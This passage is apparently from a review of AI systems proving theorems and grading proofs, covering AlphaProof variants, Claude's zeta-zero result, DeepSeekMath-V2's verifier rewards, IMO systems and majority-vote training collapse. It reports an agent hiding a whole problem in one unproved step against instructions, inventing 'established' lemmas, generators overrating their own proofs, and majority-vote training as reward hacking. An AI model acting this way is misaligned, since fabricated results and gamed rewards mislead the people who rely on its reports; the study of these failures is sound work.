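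| Problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with ranking | D: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

Ranking without AlphaProof did worse than the basic loop on all three problems. The difference on problem 125 is a single success and could easily be chance, but the other two differences are harder to dismiss. So ranking alone can't explain D's advantage on problem 125. Perhaps the pool becomes useful once AlphaProof has established which gaps can be closed, because the model then has facts as well as opinions. Sharing work may also matter more than the ratings, because D did worse than the basic agent when the team ran it with a single subagent drawing on the pool.

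The comparison favours agent D because it included only the nine problems D had solved, leaving out any that A could solve and D had missed. That makes basic agent A's nine out of nine more impressive, but it doesn't show how A would have done on the other 344. Chance also played a large part in the selection. D solved problem 152 in only one of the ten later attempts, so a second run over the full list would probably have solved a somewhat different set of problems.

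The choice of model made a bigger difference than any of these additions. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when Gemini 3.0 Flash or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. Gemini 3.0 Flash also ranked the sketches, so the judge was comparing unfinished attempts at problems it couldn't solve. Such attempts give a judge much less to go on than a finished proof would, even though checking can be easier than solving.

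### Three goals out of four

Tsoukalas and colleagues also read the top-rated sketches for a random sample of the problems D had failed to solve. The agent had often moved the entire difficulty into one "sorry", inside a helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite explicit instructions not to do this. On several other problems, the best sketches relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature, but the team found that the agent had made them up.

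Such sketches get good ratings because the strategy is clear and everything compiles except one lemma, which looks like a known fact. A judge has to know the field or try to prove the lemma to notice that the sketch has made no progress. Lean still prevents any of these sketches from passing as a finished proof, so a mistaken rating wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

Something similar happened during the work that led to a real solution of Erdős problem 125. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and set B contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

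In the run the paper shows, the model decided the answer was no and wrote a sketch with four gaps. AlphaProof worked on them for ten minutes and closed three, all about the sizes of the sets. The log recorded "3/4 proved".

Three of the four goals had been proved, but the hard part of the proof hadn't started. The fourth goal was to show that the lower density is zero, which is the problem itself. Bounds on the sizes of A and B can't settle it. Below one million, A has 8,192 members and B has 1,024, so they form more than eight million pairs, enough to produce every number in that range. A proof has to show that many pairs have the same sums and that, at certain scales, the sums miss most other numbers.

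The remaining goal was too big, so the model split it into three lemmas. One finds powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, another shows that the sums leave gaps at those scales, and the last derives the zero density. The split lowered the share of goals proved from three out of four to three out of six. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

AlphaProof's rule for split proofs would handle this case better, because the overall score can't improve until the hardest branch's score does. But the rule would need a good estimate for that branch, which here was an open problem.

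People can learn more from a sketch than from a rating. The mathematicians who worked with the system reported that its failed attempts helped them understand a problem. Since Lean had already checked the rest, they could go straight to the unresolved goals and judge how hard those were.

### Two thirds of the zeros

Mathematical research often begins before there is anything to write in Lean. In August 2026, Anthropic described a long search of this kind by an unreleased version of Claude. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis.

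In its first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs without human editing, reports that the earlier work left a list of 106 ideas that had passed their own tests. When Claude reread the list in a new session, it found known theorems in other words, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing, and near-tautologies. A statement equivalent to the hypothesis can look like a reduction but leave all of the work to do, just as a sketch with one "sorry" can.

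In the new session, one instance of Claude coordinated about sixty subagents through written instructions. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function. These checks are good for catching a wrong formula, but much less useful for judging whether an argument is close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Every nontrivial zero computed so far lies on the critical line, so any consequence of the hypothesis will agree with the data.

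The coordinator therefore also required a control. Some functions resemble zeta in important ways but have zeros off the critical line. If an argument for the Riemann hypothesis works equally well for one of these functions, it must contain a mistake, because it would prove something false. This test can rule out an approach long before the proof is complete.

When Sumner asked which steps would bring a proof closer, the coordinator listed six, starting with a tool for rejecting bad ideas and ending with a proof of the hypothesis itself. It expected the earlier steps to yield theorems or tools and called the last two a moonshot. The fifth step was to construct a mathematical object whose existence would imply the hypothesis. A subagent soon showed that this was no easier than proving the hypothesis, so the last two steps were effectively the same.

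The same subagent found that a natural candidate for the object had negative directions where the construction needed only positive ones. The coordinator treated this as one more obstacle and left it alone for twelve hours before considering whether counting the negative directions could limit the number of zeros off the line. The next subagent found that the count it could compute was always zero, so it gave no limit. But by counting the positive directions instead, it found an argument that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. Another subagent raised this to two thirds, and a better choice of test functions added the last half a percentage point.

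Dropping the least promising rung would have lost the result. According to the account, two of the sixty subagents contributed the core ideas. Thirty made attempts on the hypothesis, and Claude refuted, closed or never used those attempts.

The coordinator's first reaction to the claim of one half was "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the argument to three referees and told them to find the error without reading one another's reports. One found a gap and suggested a repair. Other subagents searched the literature and rederived a key step from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist read the paper. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated it, and Claude and another staff member produced a Lean proof. The refereeing was a useful filter, but it was one model checking its own work, and the outside checks settled whether the argument was correct.

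Claude had been too pessimistic at the start. When told to trust its abilities, it answered that the lack of a partial proof was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Sumner kept sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its doubt that it could make meaningful progress. Claude was right that it had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it underestimated what else it might find. Anthropic suggests that the model had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models were, which would mean that its self-assessment partly described older models.

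It's hard to say how much the encouragement contributed, because the second session also went much deeper than the first. Encouraging every doubtful agent would be unwise, since many are already overconfident. The encouragement seems to have helped here by keeping the search going without lowering the standard for accepting a result.

The percentage is a poor measure of progress towards proving the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares even though they make up 0% of the whole numbers. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

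### How Alpöge chose a direction

The proof that Lean's kernels accepted in November came from a different approach, and a mathematician chose much of the route. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note that Alpöge published with the proof.

Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. Roughly, it builds a function of limited degree that vanishes many times at each of the points to be counted. Such a function can vanish only so many times in total, which limits the number of points. The argument is hard to copy for ordinary primes because it uses derivatives to detect multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, and there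 is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge began with a toy setting that contained two quite different ideas. One was new and gave a very simple treatment of what the note calls one of the "shadows" of the hypothesis, a result mathematicians had been very proud of. He then looked for the corresponding situation in the full problem and steered the work towards it. To make the same tricks work there, he and Claude examined chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

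A toy setting is an easier variant of the target, much like those AlphaProof trains on. But AlphaProof learns only from whether it can prove a variant, while Alpöge also cared about how the proof worked and whether the same mechanism could exist in the full problem. The method made a famous result easy, which was a good reason to take it seriously. Solving another easy case by brute force would have been much weaker evidence.

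After that, by Alpöge's account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The note's one example is the choice of how many theta lifts to chain together, where each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, though in hindsight it seemed to him the only possible choice.

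The note describes a direction that succeeded, so it can't show how often the same kind of judgement picks one that fails. Expert steering isn't always necessary. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Outside estimates put the proof much further away than it was. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a resolution around 2035. When asked for the chance of success within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later wrote that its biggest error was not taking the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist.

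## Can a model learn to grade written proofs, including its own?

Mathematicians and many AI systems write most of their proofs in ordinary prose. Lean can't check prose, so these AI systems need another kind of grader. The three referees that examined Claude's argument about the zeta function's zeros were copies of Claude with different instructions, so their verdict was only as reliable as Claude's ability to spot mistakes in a written proof.

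Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained a model both to write proofs and to grade them, starting from scores that mathematicians had given.

### Learning from expert scores

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that require a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the attempts. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a large gap. A proof that cited a published result without proving it couldn't get a 1. That rule would have prevented a score of 1 for the sketches in which AlphaProof Nexus relied on "established" lemmas it had made up.

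The verifier reads a problem and a proof, but no official solution. It lists the flaws it finds and predicts the score an expert gave the proof. If the expert gave s and the verifier predicts s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as the response has the required format. For a proof the expert scored 0, a prediction of 0 earns the full reward, 0.5 earns half and 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn all of it while reporting flaws that don't exist. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier still gets the full reward if it misses that error and gives the proof 0 because it wrongly rejects a valid induction further down. The false objection does little harm if people only want to sort good proofs from bad ones. But a model that revises the proof in response will rewrite the valid induction and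 leave the error in place.

To fix this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticism, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verdict. The verifier's reward is now its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so the invented objection to the induction should get little or no reward. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This is the same generation–verification gap, applied to criticism instead of proofs.

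The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its score predictions stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that measured this gain had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

### A reward for admitting flaws

The team then used the verifier's score as the reward for training a proof generator. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to rate the proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found errors. It could repair a proof when given the verifier's comments, so its weakness was in assessing its own work.

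Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment too. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the generator gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's score for the written self-assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Take a fatally flawed proof, with s = 0. If the generator gives itself 0 and describes the flaw accurately, so that m = 1, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, then |s′ − s| = 1 and it earns nothing. The other cases work the same way:

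| Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with accurate reasons | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with accurate reasons | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 1 | 1, with accurate reasons | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The weights make it pointless to write a bad proof on purpose and rate it accurately, because a correct proof with a wrong self-assessment still scores three times as high.

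The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that a single self-score of 1 may mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong. Suppose the verifier gives the generator's proof a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Ignoring m, a self-score of 1 adds 0.24p to the reward on average and a self-score of 0 adds 0.24(1 − p), so calling the proof perfect gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above one half.

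The last row of the table is more troubling because it shows that the reward favours honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses an error in a proof, s is 1. A generator that reports the error then earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect earns up to 1.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so the team replaced the experts with repeated grading. The verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times, and it counts as confirmed if most of those checks support it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

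This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement when they checked, but they give no figure for the agreement.

Repetition helps because one reading often misses an error that another would catch. If each reading has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, 64 independent readings miss it only about once in 850 proofs. At 1% per reading, they miss it 53% of the time. The procedure can therefore train a verifier to catch reliably the errors that the current one catches only occasionally. But no number of readings will reveal an error the model never recognises. If that is a proof's only error, the procedure labels the proof as perfect, and the next verifier learns from that label.

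### Searching until all 64 checks pass

For the hardest problems, the final model both writes and grades the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs and selects eight analyses of each, preferably ones that report flaws. It then writes one revision per analysis, producing 512 new drafts. If each draft also gets 64 gradings, a round requires another 32,768. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds.

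Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It solved four of the six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work.

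This expert grading is stronger evidence than the experiments scored by the team's verifier, because the generator was trained to get high scores from that verifier. But the expert grading covers only 24 problems, all from contests much like those in the training data.

### A stricter judge may not understand more

A trained grader can improve its scores without getting better at mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) studied generative verifiers, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. On one public collection of graded proofs, they tested a rule that ignores the mathematics. It accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't mention a triangle and the proof contains three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than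 GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often get geometry wrong, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs used dashes to separate sections.

The instructions also matter a lot. With one prompt, a small open model accepted almost every correct proof in a harder collection, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs raised that figure to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of the correct proofs.

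The team also tested the same judge on solutions to 19 hard contest problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions had right answers and half had wrong ones. Before training, the judge accepted 67% of the solutions with right answers and about 44% of those with wrong ones (calculated from the published figures). After training, it accepted 17% and about 10%. It had become much stricter with both groups, but the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%.

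Some of the extra rejections may be deserved, since a right answer can come from bad reasoning. But solutions with wrong answers, which can't be correct, still made up more than a third of what the judge accepted. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mostly learned to detect faults of style, such as missing justifications. Giving the untrained judge a marking scheme for each problem did far more, raising the figure to 92%, but open problems have no marking schemes.

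### One objection is enough

If a grader misses most errors, a majority vote among several of its readings will usually miss them too. Suppose one reading has a 30% chance of catching a particular error. A majority of five independent readings catches it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five catches it 83% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof as soon as any reading finds a flaw.

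Reading a proof several times and rejecting it if any reading finds an error also produces more false alarms. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding an error in a sound proof, five readings reject 23% of sound proofs.

The simplest version checks the whole proof repeatedly, and another checks it in small sections. The third, which worked best, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first flaw. Bad drafts tend to fail early, so the system checks closely only those proofs that have already passed a quick check.

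With up to seven checks, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82% on 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

That second drop may partly reflect mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues examined cases where a model had rejected a proof that the graders had passed. Of 20 such objections from the larger GPT-5, nine identified critical errors the graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips and two were baseless. Of 20 from Qwen3-30B, a small open model, 18 were baseless. Pessimism works well with a capable verifier, but a weak one will reject sound proofs for flaws that aren't there. Expert labels are also imperfect, which limits how far anyone can use them to train or test a grader.

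Better checking also helped a system solve problems. Without checks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems and used about 129,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Repeated whole-proof checks raised the score to 17 using 1.3 million tokens, and the halving method reached 22 using just under a million. The test had only six problems, so the difference between 17 and 22 could be luck, and the score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

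Researchers disagree about whether judging proofs step by step helps. Mahdavi and colleagues found no benefit, while Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, found one only for certain errors. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each with a stated justification, and language models check whether that justification covers the whole change. On 95 proofs with planted errors, it caught 94.7%, against 83.2% for judges that read the proof as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 91% against 63%. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misapplied theorems. This makes sense, because unstated assumptions are easy to miss in fluent prose, whereas a wrong number is visible in any format.

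### An open recipe at the 2026 olympiad

A team at Nvidia combined many of these ideas in a system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the standard release, one fine-tuned on worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The system worked without Lean, other tools or internet access.

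The reinforcement learning mostly followed DeepSeek's reward, but with the weight on self-assessment set to zero, so the generator got credit only for its proof. A strong result therefore doesn't require rewarding honest self-assessment, at least when a panel of graders reads every draft.

For each problem, the three versions write 384 first attempts. The two specially trained versions each grade every attempt eight times, and the search accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are full marks. Otherwise, the models revise the best drafts for up to seven more rounds. Another 48 gradings of each finalist, on the olympiad's 0-to-7 scale, then determine which proof is submitted.

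Moshkov and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, with a jury of three models from other companies deciding which were correct:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 8 of 8 gradings | 32% | 23% |
| Reinforcement-trained model, 8 of 8 | 12% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69% |
| Both trained models, 16 of 16 (used in the contest) | 1.1% | 81% |
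| Both trained models, 14 of 16 | 17% | 59% |
| Both trained models, 12 of 16 | 25% | 31% |

Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is tolerable because these proofs stay in the pool, keep their high average scores and will probably get another revision. Accepting an incorrect proof is worse because it can end the search. Allowing two dissenting grades would have let in about 27 more correct proofs from the set and about 28 more incorrect ones.

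The two trained models also catch different errors. On its own, the fine-tuned model accepted eight incorrect proofs, six of which the reinforcement-trained model rejected. Of the 25 proofs that passed the full panel, the jury gave full marks to 23. One of the other two lost a point on a technicality. The other got 0 because its argument relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold and its conclusion has a counterexample. That proof had received full marks in all 16 gradings, and it also received them in eight more by the standard model.

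At the contest, official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. The panel had accepted proofs for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, and all four earned full marks. The system found no acceptable proof for Problems 3 and 6, and its best attempts got one point each.

Finding the six submitted proofs took about 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours, and the whole run used more than three times as much. Problem 1 took under 6 million tokens, while Problem 2 took about 227 million.

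### Other results at the olympiad

Natural-language systems had improved quickly by then. When *MathArena* (2025) tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems, none reached 40%, although unreleased systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 points that summer. A year later, a score of 30 points was well below the best.

Chen reports that the model with the perfect score, RedNote's dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and they had to submit their solutions within a time limit. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) describes an unofficial test in which an investor gave the problems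 to four more systems and reported 42 points for each.

These scores don't show how well a system can judge its own work, because they also depend on how it arrived at its submission. In 2025, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods or how much computation they used (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*). Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* ran each model several times on the 2026 problems and kept its best score on each problem. A contestant has to choose a proof before grading, so such a test leaves out the skill a verifier provides.

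That choice can lower the score. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes another system in which one model writes, grades and revises proofs. A summary, also titled *MaxProof*, reports that the search raised the model's score on the 2025 IMO from 27 to 35. Across that contest and the 2026 US olympiad, it fell short of full marks on three of twelve problems. It lacked the key idea on one, and on the other two it had a proof worth six points out of seven but submitted a worse one.

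### Whether a trained self-check is still intrinsic

DeepSeekMath-V2 grades its own proof of a new problem using only the problem and the proof, so the signal is intrinsic under the definition used here. But the model learned to grade from mathematicians' scores, which makes it very different from the model that He and colleagues trained on its own verdicts about arithmetic puzzles. AlphaProof's estimate of the remaining steps is also intrinsic when used but learned from outside information.

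The experts' influence also becomes less direct as training goes on. DeepSeek's last two rounds used only automatic labels. Nvidia's fine-tuning data included 236,360 proof-grading examples from a pipeline of language models, so mathematicians influenced much of those graders' training only indirectly. An error that the experts overlooked, or one that appears only in harder mathematics, could go uncorrected through every stage.

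There is little evidence from harder problems. On Problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 olympiad, Nemotron's average grades were too high, and it estimated its total score at about 32 when the official result was 30. The jury of other companies' models later graded the proofs and made almost exactly the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. Using another company's model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent grade.

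Harder problems would make the verdicts less reliable even if the graders' error rates stayed the same. Nemotron's full panel accepted 19% of the correct proofs and 1.1% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, about 94% of the proofs that pass will be correct if half of a system's drafts are correct, but only about one in seven will be if one draft in a hundred is correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because the test set contained unusually many near misses, but nobody has measured the error rates on research problems.

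Humans still grade AI answers to research problems when the result matters. Castelvecchi reports in *Nature* that the First Proof project gave ten research-level problems to four AI systems and had a jury of anonymous mathematicians judge the answers. The best system scored 6 out of 10. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, but for the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, confidence in the proof came from checking it in Lean.

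## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence or majority vote?

Proof graders learn at least partly from mathematicians' scores, which are expensive and don't exist for problems that nobody can solve. A cheaper kind of training rewards a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts, so it needs no outside answers or scores.

This can work because confidence often goes with correctness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers from a small model for each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 contest problems. The model's frequent answers were mostly right and its rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of false rewards.

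He et al. tested several such rewards in long training runs. Early on, their model improved as much as one trained on the correct answers. In nearly every setting they tried, it later got worse while its reward kept rising.

### Turning confidence into a number

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let Pₜ be the whole list of probabilities at position t, and let pₜ be the probability of the token the model then wrote. For a response of T tokens, the main intrinsic rewards are:

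| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ D(U‖Pₜ) | Probabilities far from an even spread |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(Pₜ) | Little uncertainty at each token |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ | Likely tokens, on average |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | A likely response as a whole |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the other attempts |

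H is the entropy, −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token. D(U‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities P are from the uniform distribution U. With a two-token vocabulary, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a divergence of 0. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a divergence of 0.51, so both rewards are higher for the 90–10 split.

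The majority vote compares only final answers, not token probabilities. It therefore suits problems with a short answer that a program can extract, but is hard to apply to proofs.

### How the majority grows

He and colleagues work out what majority-vote training does to a single problem. Each update tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the current model,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to what it was. The solution is to multiply the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1, and all others have r = 0. If the majority answer has a share p of the responses, its share after a full update is

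p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds make this simpler:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.60, its odds start at 1.5. The first update multiplies the odds by 2.72, which raises them to 4.08 and the share to 0.80. The second raises the odds to 11.1 and the share to 0.92.

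This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. So if the majority answer is wrong and the right one starts with a share of 0.30, the same two updates reduce that share to 0.15 and then 0.06.

The share keeps growing because each update measures the divergence from the current model, which the previous update has already shifted. If training measured it from the original model instead, the share would stop at 0.80. He and colleagues tried adding such a fixed anchor with β = 0.005, but it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The formula suggests this is because e^(1/β) is e^200 at that β, so even the anchored solution puts almost all the probability on the majority answer.

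Their convergence theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that each update goes at least some fixed fraction of the way to its optimum. The majority answer's share then approaches 1, and the other answers' combined share shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches its optimum, that combined share is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each update, or about 0.37 when β = 1. The final model always gives the original majority answer, and it keeps the original proportions among the different solutions that lead to it. Researchers call this sharpening, because training makes already likely answers more likely without adding new information.

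To check the theorem, the team trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem made up only 7% to 15% of the rollouts. That answer remained the most common throughout training, and after 50 steps its share was 98.5% to 99.8%. An answer can therefore take over even if it starts without a majority.

Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, so the vote is noisier. If 60% of a model's attempts give one answer and 40% give another, the less common answer wins a majority in about 17% of groups of eight. Those updates push the model toward the less common answer, so a real run can take longer to settle or settle on a different answer.

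### Early gains, then collapse

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of contest problems. At first, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then the test scores fell. The model kept collecting more reward, but the rewards agreed less and less with the correct answers. This is reward hacking, because the model can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time it attempts a problem.

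The team tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of rollouts and KL penalties. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Training collapsed sooner when more rollouts voted on each problem. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so the model converges on that answer faster, even when it is wrong.

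The other rewards failed in different ways. Sequence probability favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 0.35 for a ten-token response and about 0.00003 for a hundred-token one. The model learned to give very short answers. Token entropy and average log-probability avoid this by averaging over tokens, but they reward repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next copy almost perfectly, so padding a response with copies raises the reward.

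Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. In some tests, self-certainty didn't collapse at all, though it didn't improve the model much. The claim that every intrinsic reward eventually fails is therefore a little too strong. The full proof also covers only majority voting. He et al. sketch a proof for the entropy and probability rewards and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

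### Wrong answers that still help

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, the team trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

But training on one problem can help with another. The team chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. The model still got those six wrong, but it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Training had made it favor its most confident responses more strongly in general, and on these two problems those responses were usually right.

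Whether the model collapsed also depended heavily on the size of the training set. The team trained it for 600 steps on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When the team repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

This seems surprising, since the smallest set gave the model 600 chances to memorise its mistakes on each problem. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers with small, local changes, while hundreds of problems force it to change its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32. When they trained the model on 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong, it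 became more confident in those wrong answers but still improved on two contests.

### Training on the test itself

A system working on a new exam or a single hard project has only a small set of problems to train on. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the questions it has to answer, using the majority vote among its own answers in place of the correct ones. When He and colleagues trained a model this way on 40 contest problems, it improved and didn't collapse.

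A model trained on its own majority vote can even beat that vote. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time. If training had only locked in each initial majority, the model couldn't have done much better than the original vote. But the theorem treats each problem separately, and the six-problem experiment shows how training on one problem can change the answer to another. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL made the model better at solving problems. Their evidence comes from a model family that also improves with meaningless rewards, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

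These results support a modest use of intrinsic rewards. They need no labels, and a short training run on a small set of problems can make a model more consistent and often more accurate. But a rising majority share is an unreliable sign of progress on any particular problem, because it rises for wrong answers too.

### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also found that the timing of this collapse predicted how much a model gained from ordinary RLVR, where a program checks the answers. They trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards matched the correct ones. Models that reached this step later gained more from RLVR. The step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256.

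With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps. Finding these collapse points took about 1.2 billion tokens, against 6.7 billion for training all seven in the ordinary way. The test is therefore an efficient way to choose which model to train, though seven models are a small sample. The team also says the test needs no correct answers, but their definition of the collapse step compares the rewards with those the correct answers would give. Anyone who uses the test as defined therefore needs answers to the training problems.

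### Checking arithmetic

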